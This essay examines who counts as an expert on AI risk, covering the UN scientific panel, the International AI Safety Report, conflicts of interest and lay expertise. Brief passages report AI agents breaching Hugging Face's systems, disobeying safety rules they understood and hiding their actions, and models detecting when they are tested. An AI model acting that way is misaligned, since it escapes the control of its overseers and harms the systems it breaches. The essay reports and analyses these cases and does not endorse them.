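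Another objection, which applies to every expert, however independent, is that some questions about AI risk are not technical. Engineers can estimate how likely a model is to help a hacker, and economists can estimate what a delay would cost. But in a democracy, elected officials have a better claim than experts to decide how much risk people should accept for faster medical research, and who should bear it. On this view, Newsom was entitled to overrule Hinton, and Trump to overrule Anthropic.

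That claim is weaker when voters cannot see the decision. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, criticises the June order for relying on broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency normally publishes a proposal and anyone can submit evidence against it. The NSA's threshold combines a measurement of how well a model hacks with a judgement about how much hacking ability is too much, and both are secret. Newsom's critics could dispute his claim that smaller models might be just as dangerous because his veto message was public, but Anthropic's critics and defenders have had no comparable document to argue about.

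## International scientific panels on AI

Governments hear mainly from experts they have chosen, so they can disagree about the facts before they discuss policy. An international scientific panel tries to prevent this by giving them all the same summary of the research. Two such efforts now cover AI. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain launched with other countries in 2023, assesses the risks of general-purpose systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up in 2025, also covers the benefits of AI and its effects on work, health and human rights. Yoshua Bengio has chaired the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

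The members of an international scientific panel on AI mainly review existing studies and run few new experiments for it. They agree on the wording of a summary and publish it under an official name. Ministers can then cite the summary without having read the studies. Salvaggio, who criticised the UN panel's definition of AI, warns that any blind spot in the UN's assessment will pass into the policies that rely on it.

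The first report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), published in July, has two passages on employment, one more cautious than the other, and a minister could quote either as the view of the UN's experts. The first cites an American study that found a relative fall of roughly 15 per cent in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data that show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The panel treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. That may be right, but the American figure covers only young workers in exposed jobs, so the results may differ because the studies measured different people. Near the end of the report, the panel says more cautiously that current research allows no clear conclusion about the effects on labour markets.

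### The International AI Safety Report

Britain announced the *International AI Safety Report* at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 and commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair it, according to the UK government's notice on the report. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes the launch as a British-led effort by 28 countries and the European Union. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full report in January 2025 and a second in early 2026.

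Kahl (2026) writes in *One Expert, Many Seats* that Bengio, as Chair, had authority over the report's scope and the choice of its writers and senior advisers. An Expert Advisory Panel advises him on the drafts. For the January 2025 edition, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated the panel's members, and reviewers from companies and civil society groups also sent comments. The writers kept full discretion over the content, so a government can object to a sentence through its nominee but cannot delete it.

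When experts disagree, the writers describe the range of opinion. The January 2025 edition reported that some experts thought it implausible that people would lose control of AI, some thought it likely, and others saw a modest risk that deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. An official can learn from this that the question is open, but not how many experts hold each view. The surveys described earlier show that those numbers would depend on which experts the writers counted.

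Giving one person so much control makes a long report easier to finish in a year and to keep consistent. But researchers who disagree with the Chair about which risks matter can write for the report only if the Chair invites them. A good Chair will invite such people, and nothing suggests that Bengio kept them out, but outsiders have to trust his judgement about whom to invite as well as about the science.

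### How the UN chose 40 experts

The UN involved more people in the choice. On 26 August 2025, member states adopted by consensus the General Assembly resolution on its scientific panel on AI, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting where the panel presents its findings to governments.

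Anyone could apply to join the panel between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to its FAQ on the panel. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and UNESCO reviewed them. Reviewers looked for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, then for a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes, and gave "due consideration" to candidates nominated by governments. No country could have more than two members. The Secretary-General announced the 40 names, about one for every 65 applications, on 4 February 2026, according to IISD, which reports on UN negotiations.

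The General Assembly normally approves lists of appointees without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on the list for the AI panel, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). On 12 February, 117 countries voted for the list, the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The other 72 member states did not vote. The panel's 40 members, 19 women and 21 men, serve until 11 February 2029.

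The American delegate called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to regulate or stifle a technology that would decide economic and strategic competition. The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that the delegate also refused to "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection was not transparent.

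The complaint about regulation does not apply to the panel, which cannot make or enforce rules. The complaint about selection is stronger. The UN has published its criteria, but the FAQ does not explain how reviewers weighed expertise against geography, or why they preferred one qualified applicant to another. Ukraine supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the Russian nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The UN lists him as a managing director at Sberbank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject him without withholding support from the other 39 nominees.

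AEI, an American think tank, has different doubts about the emphasis on representation. It asks whether the aim is the best possible research or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits, and points out that members are unpaid, which makes it harder for scientists in poorer countries to take part. The second point is stronger, because unpaid work suits people with well-funded employers, often technology companies or rich universities.

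Wide representation can also improve the science, because people from different backgrounds notice different failures. The UN report cites research on Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, in which machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A group drawn only from Californian laboratories would be less likely to look for such errors. Eight of the UN panel's 40 members are African nationals, a far larger share than Africans had on the Delphi panel on AI risk. However, nationality makes the UN panel look somewhat more dispersed than it is. Only two members are listed as Americans, but at least seven work mainly for American universities or companies, including the members from Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

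### What the panel concluded in July 2026

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate from the Philippines, as co-chairs. They produced their preliminary report in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the central warning is that current safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

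The panel says that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma" because they need evidence to make good decisions but may get it too late to act. It gives several reasons for the delay. Companies design most of the safety tests of their own products and choose most of the data that governments see. Models score almost perfectly on more and more tests, may have memorised some answers, and can sometimes detect that they are being tested. The panel concludes that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

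On loss of control, the panel reports that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. It adds that the gap between capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but gives no probability.

Much of the report concerns inequality between countries. American institutions produced 59 of the notable AI models of 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Citing another UN body, the panel says that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions of AI governance. Countries that rent foreign models gain access to AI but may lose control over its standards and safeguards.

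The panel also says it does not know whether gains on individual tasks will raise productivity across whole economies, how far AI increases the risk that someone deliberately starts a pandemic, or how well existing rules work in practice. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it does not advise governments on autonomous weapons.

In the UN's press release, the co-chairs went further than the text they had agreed with their colleagues. The United Nations (2026) quotes Ressa as saying that the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" are too high. Judging a risk too high depends partly on values, and the panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. Journalists reporting the panel's findings should quote the report and attribute such remarks to the speaker.

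The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, about how AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating that summer breached Hugging Face's systems. The announcement, the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. It gives two interpretations of the incident. The immediate one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. The graver one is that today's training can produce agents that pursue aims nobody gave them, disobey safety rules they understand and hide what they do. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but the panel refuses to treat that uncertainty as reassurance.

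Officials received this brief within months of the incident, while they could still use it. However, the panel issued it as an "advance unedited version", and such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report.

### Comparison with the climate panel

The obvious model for both bodies is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has assessed climate research for governments since 1988. Oweke compares it with the new UN panel in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, and argues that every such body has to balance political legitimacy with scientific credibility. A panel gains legitimacy when governments feel that it responds to their priorities and circumstances, and credibility when its members use rigorous methods and can publish findings that governments dislike. Too much government involvement damages credibility, but governments may ignore a panel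 they have no part in.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions it | British government, with other countries' support | UN General Assembly | Member governments |
| Who picks the authors | The Chair | Secretary-General proposes, General Assembly appoints | An elected bureau, mostly from names that governments put forward |
| Who reviews drafts | Government nominees and outside reviewers | The members, who may consult outsiders informally | Outside experts and governments |
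| How the text treats disagreement | Describes the range of expert views | States a "broad consensus" and lists gaps in the evidence | Rates confidence in its findings |
| Who has the last word | The Chair and writers | The members | Governments, on the summary for policymakers |
| Time between full reports | About a year | One year | Six to seven years |

The IPCC's long cycle leaves time for several rounds of review. For AI that would be far too slow. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems could complete doubled every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, the length would grow by a factor of

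2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3

between two annual reports, and by about 1,250 over six years. Nobody should expect the trend to continue unchanged for that long, but a report that took six years to write would describe systems that nobody used any more.

The role of governments is harder to settle. Governments help define the questions the IPCC examines and approve its summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dispute it later, but each one can hold out for weaker wording. Oweke says approval has grown more difficult as climate change has become more political. On AI, the United States and China would each have strong reasons to contest sentences about their own companies.

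The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed a compromise before the General Assembly settled the design of the UN's scientific panel on AI. A council of 40 states would have approved the panel's reports, which would have included notes of dissenting opinions. The council could have changed the wording, but each amendment would have needed a two-thirds majority, or 27 votes, so no single state could have changed a report alone.

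Member states chose to give governments less influence over the panel. Developing countries wanted light government guidance and more influence over nominations, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he knows the dispute first-hand, though from one side. Under the final design, governments can hear the panel's findings and ask it to take on new tasks, but they do not approve the text. Their main chance to object was when members were appointed, which helps explain why the United States objected then.

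This protects the scientists but adds to their work. A plenary of governments sets the IPCC's rules on conflicts of interest, review and decision-making, whereas the resolution on the AI panel left such rules largely undefined, so members had to write their own while also writing a report. Oweke thinks the panel can make up for the missing government role only by being open about how it works. On the day of the appointments, Britain's delegate likewise urged members to agree on and publish procedures for using evidence and managing differences of opinion.

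A panel can also satisfy scientists and still have little effect. *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, by Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, singles out two early design questions for a planned panel on drug-resistant infections: how to get findings acted on, and how to let poorer countries participate meaningfully. The AI panel has done better on participation than on getting its findings acted on, because its members come from every region but no government has to respond to its report.

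### Independence from companies, donors and the UN

Member states disagreed about whether the panel should be independent of governments, but broadly agreed that it should be independent of large technology companies. Oweke nevertheless counts four members with primary posts at such companies in the United States. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists people who work at Microsoft, Google DeepMind, Meta and Salesforce. The European Union (2025) says experts on its own scientific panel should be independent of any provider of AI systems, which would probably exclude all four.

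Members of the UN panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could create a conflict. A June 2025 draft only encouraged candidates to do so (United Nations, 2025). According to Kahl, the UN assessed declarations before nominating people and agreed on safeguards where necessary, including recusal from decisions.

In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026), Tucker, Dignum and three colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argue that readers still cannot judge whether the panel is independent. The report contains no declarations of interest by individual members. It names its donors, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but does not state how much they gave or on what conditions. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while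 the IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues say that missing information is not evidence of capture, and they disclose that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

They also object that the report obscures disagreement. The panel's mandate is to document both consensus and disagreements, but its disclaimer says only that the text represents "a broad consensus" and that no member need endorse every point. The list of evidence gaps does not solve this, because a lack of evidence is different from disagreement among members. Readers could not tell from the disclaimer if, for example, six members thought the passages on catastrophe were exaggerated and six thought they were too mild.

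Two of their other criticisms are only partly right. They say the panel relies on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, even though the panel itself warns against letting developers assess themselves. But their example, the doubling time for software tasks, comes from METR, which takes no donations from the labs, although it uses their models free of charge. They also say the report prioritises frontier AI and catastrophic risk and gives little attention to existing inequalities. Only two of its eight headline findings are mainly about advanced capabilities and agents. The others cover concentration, unequal access, languages, public information, human rights and the conditions that make AI useful. This second criticism applies better to the co-chairs' public statements and the subject chosen for the first brief.

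On 25 September 2026 the British newspaper Byline Times reported that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*). The newspaper said its investigation had found close ties between the panel and donors who financed the AI companies it assessed. This does not necessarily contradict Kahl's favourable account of the vetting, because an organisation can identify a conflict, agree on a safeguard and keep the record private. Until the UN publishes the declarations and the safeguards, outsiders can't tell whether it managed a conflict or overlooked it.

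Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for money and for authority over AI. Oweke says governments did not want the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies to run the secretariat. The office now coordinates the secretariat, and the report lists nine rapporteurs from UN bodies. The UN says that it neither directs the scientific work nor approves the findings, and that the drafting staff answer to the panel on content. Still, the members wrote that a UN-based platform was "one promising option" for talks between AI developers, governments and scientists. They may well have reached that view independently, but the UN has a clearer interest in this recommendation than in any other, and it fits poorly in a report that is not supposed to prescribe policy.

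### Yoshua Bengio's overlapping roles

No individual has more official standing on AI risk than Bengio. When the British government described his role as Chair, it introduced him as a Turing Award winner and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board. The UN lists him as co-president of LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI, and founder of Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Kahl also lists him as a member of the EU's scientific panel, chair of a group that advises the Canadian AI Safety Institute, and a member of the advisory board of the Alignment Project, a research fund run by Britain's AI Security Institute.

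Kahl examines two payments that connect these roles. In April 2025 the British government gave notice of a £720,000 contract for Mila without competition. The first reason it gave was Mila's "unique relationship" with the report's Chair, Yoshua Bengio. The practical reason was that the writers had to answer to Bengio and Mila could employ them. The government prepared the legally required conflicts assessment. When a member of the House of Lords asked whether it would publish the assessment or a summary, a minister replied that the law requires only confirmation that the assessment exists.

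The other payment is a grant of up to £697,756 over 21 months from the Alignment Project to LawZero, for a project that Bengio leads. The grant is less than 3 per cent of the £27 million that the programme had by February 2026, and it goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. A minister told the Lords, in answer to another question, that the advisory board "has no role in individual grant selection or funding decisions". The answer did not cover what interests board members had declared or whether anyone had stepped aside. Board members could also influence a programme earlier, by helping to shape its priorities. The first call for proposals came out on the day the government announced the board, so members could have shaped that call only if the government had consulted them beforehand.

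Kahl raises these as questions for the institutions, not as allegations against Bengio, and nothing in the record shows that Bengio broke a rule. Each institution checks its own decision, but none has shown that it considered how his roles affect one another.

The overlap between the International AI Safety Report and the UN report matters more for how their evidence is weighed than for money. An official who finds the same warning in both may take it as confirmation by two separate groups. But the UN panel cites the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report at least six times, including for its central claim about the evidence dilemma and for its statement that safety depends on developers' goodwill. The reference list contains that edition twice, under different numbers, so a reader could mistake it for two sources. Mila says several members of its community also contributed to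 the UN report, although the report credits three people from the United Nations University with editing and drafting support. By Goldman's reasoning, the UN report adds weight to a shared claim only to the extent that the UN panel's other members could have caught an error in the International AI Safety Report.

Bengio's colleagues on the UN panel had some opportunity to overrule him. The panel has 39 other members from many disciplines, who elected him themselves, and most have no evident connection to his institutions. He has also signed public statements on extinction and superintelligence, so readers can look for places where the text leans towards his views. But the panel has not said how it settled disagreements, so readers cannot tell how often his colleagues overruled him.

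Appointments can also lead to further appointments. Kahl refers to the Matthew effect, the sociologist Robert Merton's name for the way recognition attracts more recognition. If Britain relied partly on Bengio's UN position and later bodies relied partly on Britain's choice, his list of posts overstates how many institutions judged him independently. His research alone would still make him highly qualified.

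### Whether enough qualified people lack ties

Defenders of panels with industry members usually argue that almost everyone who understands advanced AI has some connection to the companies that build it, since these companies employ many of the field's researchers and supply others with computing power. A panel without anyone who has worked at such a company might also misread the documents that companies give it.

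This is a weak defence of appointing company staff. The UN had more than 2,600 applicants for 40 places. If only one in 50 had been qualified and had no job in the industry, that would have left 52 people. Regional and disciplinary balance would have reduced the choice, but the UN filled 36 places without staff of large American technology companies. The four it chose from those companies also bring less inside knowledge of frontier models than the defence implies. None works for OpenAI or Anthropic, and the member from Google DeepMind leads research that includes healthcare.

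The defence of appointing experts with industry ties is much stronger if "ties" include research grants, donated computing power, former students who work at AI labs and money from philanthropists who invested in those labs. Hardly any senior AI researcher would have none of these ties. Those who did might have stopped following the field, or be critics with commitments of their own, so a panel that excluded everyone with a connection would lose knowledge without becoming neutral.

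Managing most of the members' outside ties makes more sense than forbidding them. A Microsoft employee may be the best person to explain how an AI tool works in a Kenyan clinic, but should not draft the passage on whether a few companies have too much power. The panel could publish each member's declaration of interests, name the lead authors of each chapter and record which members recused themselves. The next annual report is due before the Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, so members have time to do this before governments rely on their first full assessment.

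## The standing of the public and of people affected by AI

Governments and international panels look for expertise mainly among people with degrees, publications or senior posts. Some people with none of these also have useful knowledge of a technology. A benefits clerk, for example, may notice long before the developer does that a new system keeps rejecting the same kind of applicant. Sociologists have studied how scientists treated such knowledge in earlier disputes, and two cases have become standard examples.

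### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl nuclear accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in northern England. Scientists and political leaders at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas. Scientists predicted that the ban would last about three weeks, but after that time the government extended it indefinitely. According to *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*, the early restrictions covered more than 4 million sheep, about a fifth of the national flock.

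Wynne (1992) explains in *Misunderstood misunderstanding* that the forecast failed because the scientists' model was based on alkaline clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The Cumbrian hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile and keeps passing from the soil to the grass to the lambs. Some ecologists later told Wynne that they had known this and had warned the government, which ignored them.

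The farmers knew about sheep, even though they could not have corrected the chemistry. To test whether a mineral called bentonite would bind the caesium, scientists spread it on hillside plots and fenced sheep into each one. The farmers pointed out that sheep used to roaming open hills would lose condition inside a fence, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored them, then later quietly abandoned the trial because of this problem. Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs on the cleaner valley grass for longer. Hill farmers knew that valley grass was scarce, and one said the flocks would reduce it to a desert "in days".

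Many farmers suspected that the caesium came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site, where a reactor fire in 1957 had contaminated the area and the authorities had kept much of the story secret. Scientists replied that the ratio of caesium isotopes in the fallout was a Chernobyl "fingerprint". Caesium-134 decays much faster than caesium-137, so old contamination contains about ten parts of caesium-137 to one of caesium-134, while fresh Chernobyl fallout contained about two to one. They later admitted that only about half the caesium came from Chernobyl and the rest from other sources, including weapons tests and the 1957 fire.

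The farmers were therefore partly right, although few of them could have assessed the isotope evidence. They had judged the scientists by their record and candour, much as Goldman suggests a novice should. They had also seen how uncertain the measurements were. One farmer watched an inspector retest 13 or 14 sheep that had failed and get the number of failures down to three.

### AIDS activists and clinical trials

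The farmers never gained a say in the research, but American AIDS activists did, as Epstein (1995) describes in *The Construction of Lay Expertise*. In the mid-1980s they campaigned for faster approval of experimental drugs. By the end of the decade they had turned to the design of the clinical trials that tested those drugs, and they had to learn some science to criticise it.

Mark Harrington, who had studied German art and film, stayed up one night listing the words he needed to understand, and the list grew into a fifty-page glossary for his fellow activists. The virologist Douglas Richman recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the inaccuracies in Harrington's first talk to researchers, but said Harrington later became a "very sophisticated important contributor". The activists also had power because they could bring more than a thousand protesters to a government agency,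 and because researchers needed patients to join trials and follow their rules.

Many researchers wanted "clean" trial data from similar patients who had taken no other drugs. Terry Sutton was at risk of going blind, but because he had already tried one treatment, he could not join a trial of another drug that might have saved his sight. The activists' most important argument was that such rules could make the data worse, since desperate patients lied to get into trials or secretly took other medicines once they were in. Patients were unusually well placed to know this. The activists also had allies among doctors and statisticians who already thought that trials should resemble ordinary medical practice. Researchers later admitted a wider range of patients and let them take other medicines, and activists won voting seats on the government committees that oversaw the research.

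The activists' success created a new elite among them, made up mostly of white, middle-class, well-educated men. A gap opened between these "lay experts" and the "lay lay" activists who had not learned the science. One former activist told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Some of the leaders moved back towards supporting stricter trials once hopes of a quick cure had faded and they needed firm evidence about which drugs worked, so the researchers' concern for clean data had evidently been more than professional habit.

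People affected by AI seldom have the power that patients have over a drug trial. A trial fails if patients refuse to take part, but a person whom an automated system has flagged for fraud usually cannot opt out of the system.

### People whom officials do not believe

The Cumbrian farmers felt they had suffered what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice. In *Testimonial Injustice*, Fricker (2007) says this occurs when a hearer, out of prejudice, gives a speaker less credibility than they deserve. In the central cases, the prejudice concerns the speaker's identity, such as their sex or race. An honest mistake about somebody's reliability does not count.

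According to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024), the Dutch childcare benefits scandal ran from 2004 to 2019, when the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay every benefit they had received, sometimes over the smallest mistakes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from the affected families. Konaté and Pali (2023) attribute the accusations largely to discriminatory algorithms and to harsh policies and attitudes towards people on benefits. Arts and van den Berg (2025), in *What the Dutch benefits scandal and policy's focus on ‘fraud’ can teach*, put the number of parents at 35,000 or more and say the accusations rested on ethnic profiling, which hit families from the former Caribbean colonies and Suriname especially hard.

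Officials ignored parents' complaints or rejected them without giving reasons. Hulstijn, Dong and Markovich, in *Analyzing Epistemic Injustice*, express part of what went wrong in formal logic. Let *a* be a parent, *b* an official and φ a fact, such as the parent having paid her share of the fees. K means "knows" and B means "believes". The official misjudges the parent if

K_a φ ∧ B_b ¬K_a φ,

which means that she knows φ and he believes that she does not. In a weaker version, K_a φ ∧ ¬B_b K_a φ, he merely fails to believe that she knows. The weaker formula also describes a fair official who is still waiting for a receipt, so it cannot identify an injustice without some account of why he doubts her. Hulstijn and colleagues supply one with further assumptions about how a privileged group regards a disadvantaged one.

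They also describe a second reason for disbelief. Even without prejudice, staff may be so sure that experts have tested a system properly that they treat any complaint about it as mistaken or dishonest. The Dutch evidence of ethnic profiling shows prejudice in the choice of whom to accuse, but officials may have disbelieved accused parents of every background. Comparing how officials treat complaints from different groups could expose prejudice. If officials reject everybody's complaints equally, parents instead need an independent reviewer who can check the system's data.

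American police have similarly trusted facial recognition. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. Lacsina, in *Woman jailed for nearly 6 months after facial-recognition lead seeks $10 million*, reports that bank records helped to clear Angela Lipps and that police acknowledged errors. Someone who paid only in cash might not have had such records. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky let a similar lawsuit proceed, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). According to the complaint, the detective's department had a policy of treating matches only as leads. These cases fit Fricker's definition only if prejudice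 made officers discount the suspects' denials, and too much trust in the software would explain the arrests just as well.

### Data workers and missing concepts

Fricker's other category, hermeneutical injustice, arises when prejudice has left a society without the concepts people need to understand or explain an important part of their lives. Before the term "sexual harassment" existed, women struggled to say what was wrong with behaviour that others dismissed as flirting. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* summarises work by the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson that allows for a variation. A disadvantaged group may understand its situation well, but more powerful people cannot follow its account because they developed their own concepts without the group.

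Anderson's version fits data workers, who label examples for training AI and screen out violent or sexual material. Many work in poorer countries for contractors of large technology companies. AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* cites testimony that moderators could lose pay for missing automated targets even when a post was complex and unclear, because the software treated every decision as equally difficult. The moderators knew what was wrong, but a manager relying on figures that don't record difficulty would see only that they were working slowly.

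*Research in the Wild* (Kherroubi Garcia, 2026) applies Fricker's idea of hermeneutical injustice more broadly but less convincingly. It argues that technology executives commit this injustice by using so much jargon with the public that most people have to take their word for things. Jargon does exclude people, but a good reporter can explain a term like "agentic AI", whereas the moderators need their employers to measure something new.

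Some researchers now treat data workers as colleagues. *Methodological Considerations for Centering Workers' Epistemic Authority in AI Research* (Miceli, Dinika et al., 2025) describes a project in which 25 data workers from ten countries, including Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil, Colombia, Venezuela and Syria, investigated their own workplaces. They were paid, chose their own questions and kept ownership of the results, which included reports, comics and documentaries on subjects such as unpaid work and psychological harm. In *Data Workers Inquiry*, an interview with the German site netzpolitik.org, Miceli said that data workers who do this research "know what to ask and how" and quickly win other workers' trust.

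The project recruited only people already involved in organising workers, partly because they knew how to handle the risks of speaking out. The choice was sensible, but it raises the problem that Epstein's activist described, since organisers may not speak for colleagues who are content or afraid. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), which members of the African Content Moderators Union helped to write, has a similar limit because it draws on 81 questionnaires designed around the union's goals. Both projects are good evidence that particular abuses occur, but not of how common they are.

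### Who is missing from the debate

People in poorer countries also know things that the main AI institutions don't. Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues, then at Google, argued in 2021 that standard methods for making algorithms fair rest on Western assumptions that often fail in India. A developer who checks a system for race and sex bias may not think to check for caste bias, and phone data can misrepresent women who share a handset with their family. An Indian researcher would be more likely to spot both problems, but few members of the Delphi panel on AI risk came from Asia.

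Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* quotes a 2025 Brookings Institution article, which argued that the dominant discussion of AI safety mainly serves institutions in rich countries and often favours abstract future scenarios over harms to marginalised people. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and trains people to make videos about AI safety, asks how anyone can design a solution for him without knowing how he feels. His point is stronger for some questions than for others. A fluent speaker can judge much more easily whether a safeguard works in Hindi or Swahili, but where a tester grew up does not affect whether a model can help someone build a weapon.

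### Whom the public hears and trusts

Most people learn about AI from the news, where company voices are prominent. Kherroubi Garcia complains that "CEO said a thing" has become a journalistic genre, though he offers no count. In an older study that supports him, researchers at Oxford's Reuters Institute examined 760 articles in British news outlets in 2018 and found that a third of the sources came from industry, nearly twice the share from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, and coverage may have changed since.

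Companies are often quoted on AI, but they are not widely trusted. In a Pew Research Center report of April 2025, 59 per cent of American adults had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62 per cent had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Among the AI experts in the same study, the figures were slightly lower, at 55 and 53 per cent. The two questions concerned different tasks, so the answers do not show which institution people would believe about a danger. In a 2025 report by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, people in 47 countries had more confidence in universities than in companies or governments to develop and use AI in the public interest.

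Other polls measure feelings about AI itself. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which American voters' views of AI were, on balance, more negative than their views of ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. It also cites a 2025 poll by Seismic in which existential risk came last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. A danger can come last on such a list without people thinking it negligible, as the surveys of researchers also showed.

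None of these polls can show whether a warning is more persuasive from a scientist than from an executive. That would take an experiment in which everyone reads the same warning and only the speaker changes. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments varied the subject of the headlines instead.

Religious leaders have a different kind of standing, as moral authorities for their followers. In May 2025, two days after his election, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI posed new challenges for "human dignity, justice and labour". The Pope has no special knowledge of whether engineers can control a model, but many of the world's 1.4 billion Catholics regard him as an authority on how people should treat one another. A Catholic engineer could consistently defer to him on the dignity of work but not on training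 methods. People of other faiths or none have no reason to defer to him, but they can still assess his arguments.

### What a citizens' panel can add

Polls record what people think before they have heard much about a subject, whereas citizens' panels give a small group time to learn and discuss. In November 2023, during the week of Britain's AI summit at Bletchley Park, the campaign group Connected by Data ran a People's Panel on AI in London. Its 11 members were selected at random to reflect a range of backgrounds. They attended the AI Fringe, a series of public events with speakers from companies, universities and civil society, and discussed what they had heard with the help of professional facilitators.

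The panel's members called for a global body to govern AI that would include citizens and affected groups as well as governments and companies. They also wanted citizens at the centre of British decisions about AI, and training for people whose jobs would change. The government had not commissioned the panel and had no duty to respond, so the recommendations had little direct effect.

A panel of eleven people cannot statistically represent a country, and it recommended more public involvement, which the organisers already favoured. But the exercise counts against the assumption that ordinary people need technical training before they have anything to say about governing AI. A government that wanted useful advice could convene a larger panel, let opposing experts choose some of the speakers, and promise in advance to publish a reply.

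### Dividing technical questions from political ones

Wider participation can lower the quality of technical work. Epstein recounts how the organisers of a 1992 scientific conference on Lyme disease rejected several presentations, then reinstated them because patients' groups demanded it, although this demand was not evidence that the research was sound.

The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a mass movement for AI safety would drop existential risk in favour of causes that draw crowds, such as stopping data centres, and would damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replied in Transformer that Congress will deal with AI in some way, and that the groups that have organised will shape the law. Both could be right, because Leicht is concerned with the quality of proposals and McCoy with their chances of passing.

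Collins and Evans answer the objection about quality by separating expertise from political rights. They argue that only people with relevant expertise, certified or not, should settle technical questions, but that every citizen has a right to take part in political ones. On this view, the scientists should have listened to the Cumbrian farmers because the farmers were experts on hill sheep, not because they were members of the public. A Londoner who had never kept sheep could have added nothing to the bentonite trial, but had as much right as any farmer or physicist to an opinion on how much radioactivity the law should allow in lamb.

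For catastrophic risk from AI, this means that experts estimate the danger and citizens or their representatives decide how much of it to accept. This division is hard to maintain when experts report their estimate. Suppose citizens set a limit of 1 in 1,000 a year, and evaluators think a model's risk is probably about 1 in 2,000 but could be as high as 1 in 200. The model passes if they report their best guess and fails if they report the upper figure. The evidence is the same either way, and the choice depends on how cautious society wants to be, which is a political matter. Waldman concludes in *The Physicist and The Sheep Farmer*, a later essay on the Cumbrian case, that expertise in politics is "never unmediated", and choosing which figure to report is a small example of this.

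Collins and Evans's distinction can still hold if citizens answer a fuller question. They could decide that a model may go ahead only if evaluators are at least 95 per cent confident that its risk of catastrophe is below 1 in 1,000. They would also have to define catastrophe, which the organisers of the Delphi study had to do themselves. Evaluators could then apply the rule without making the political choice for everyone.

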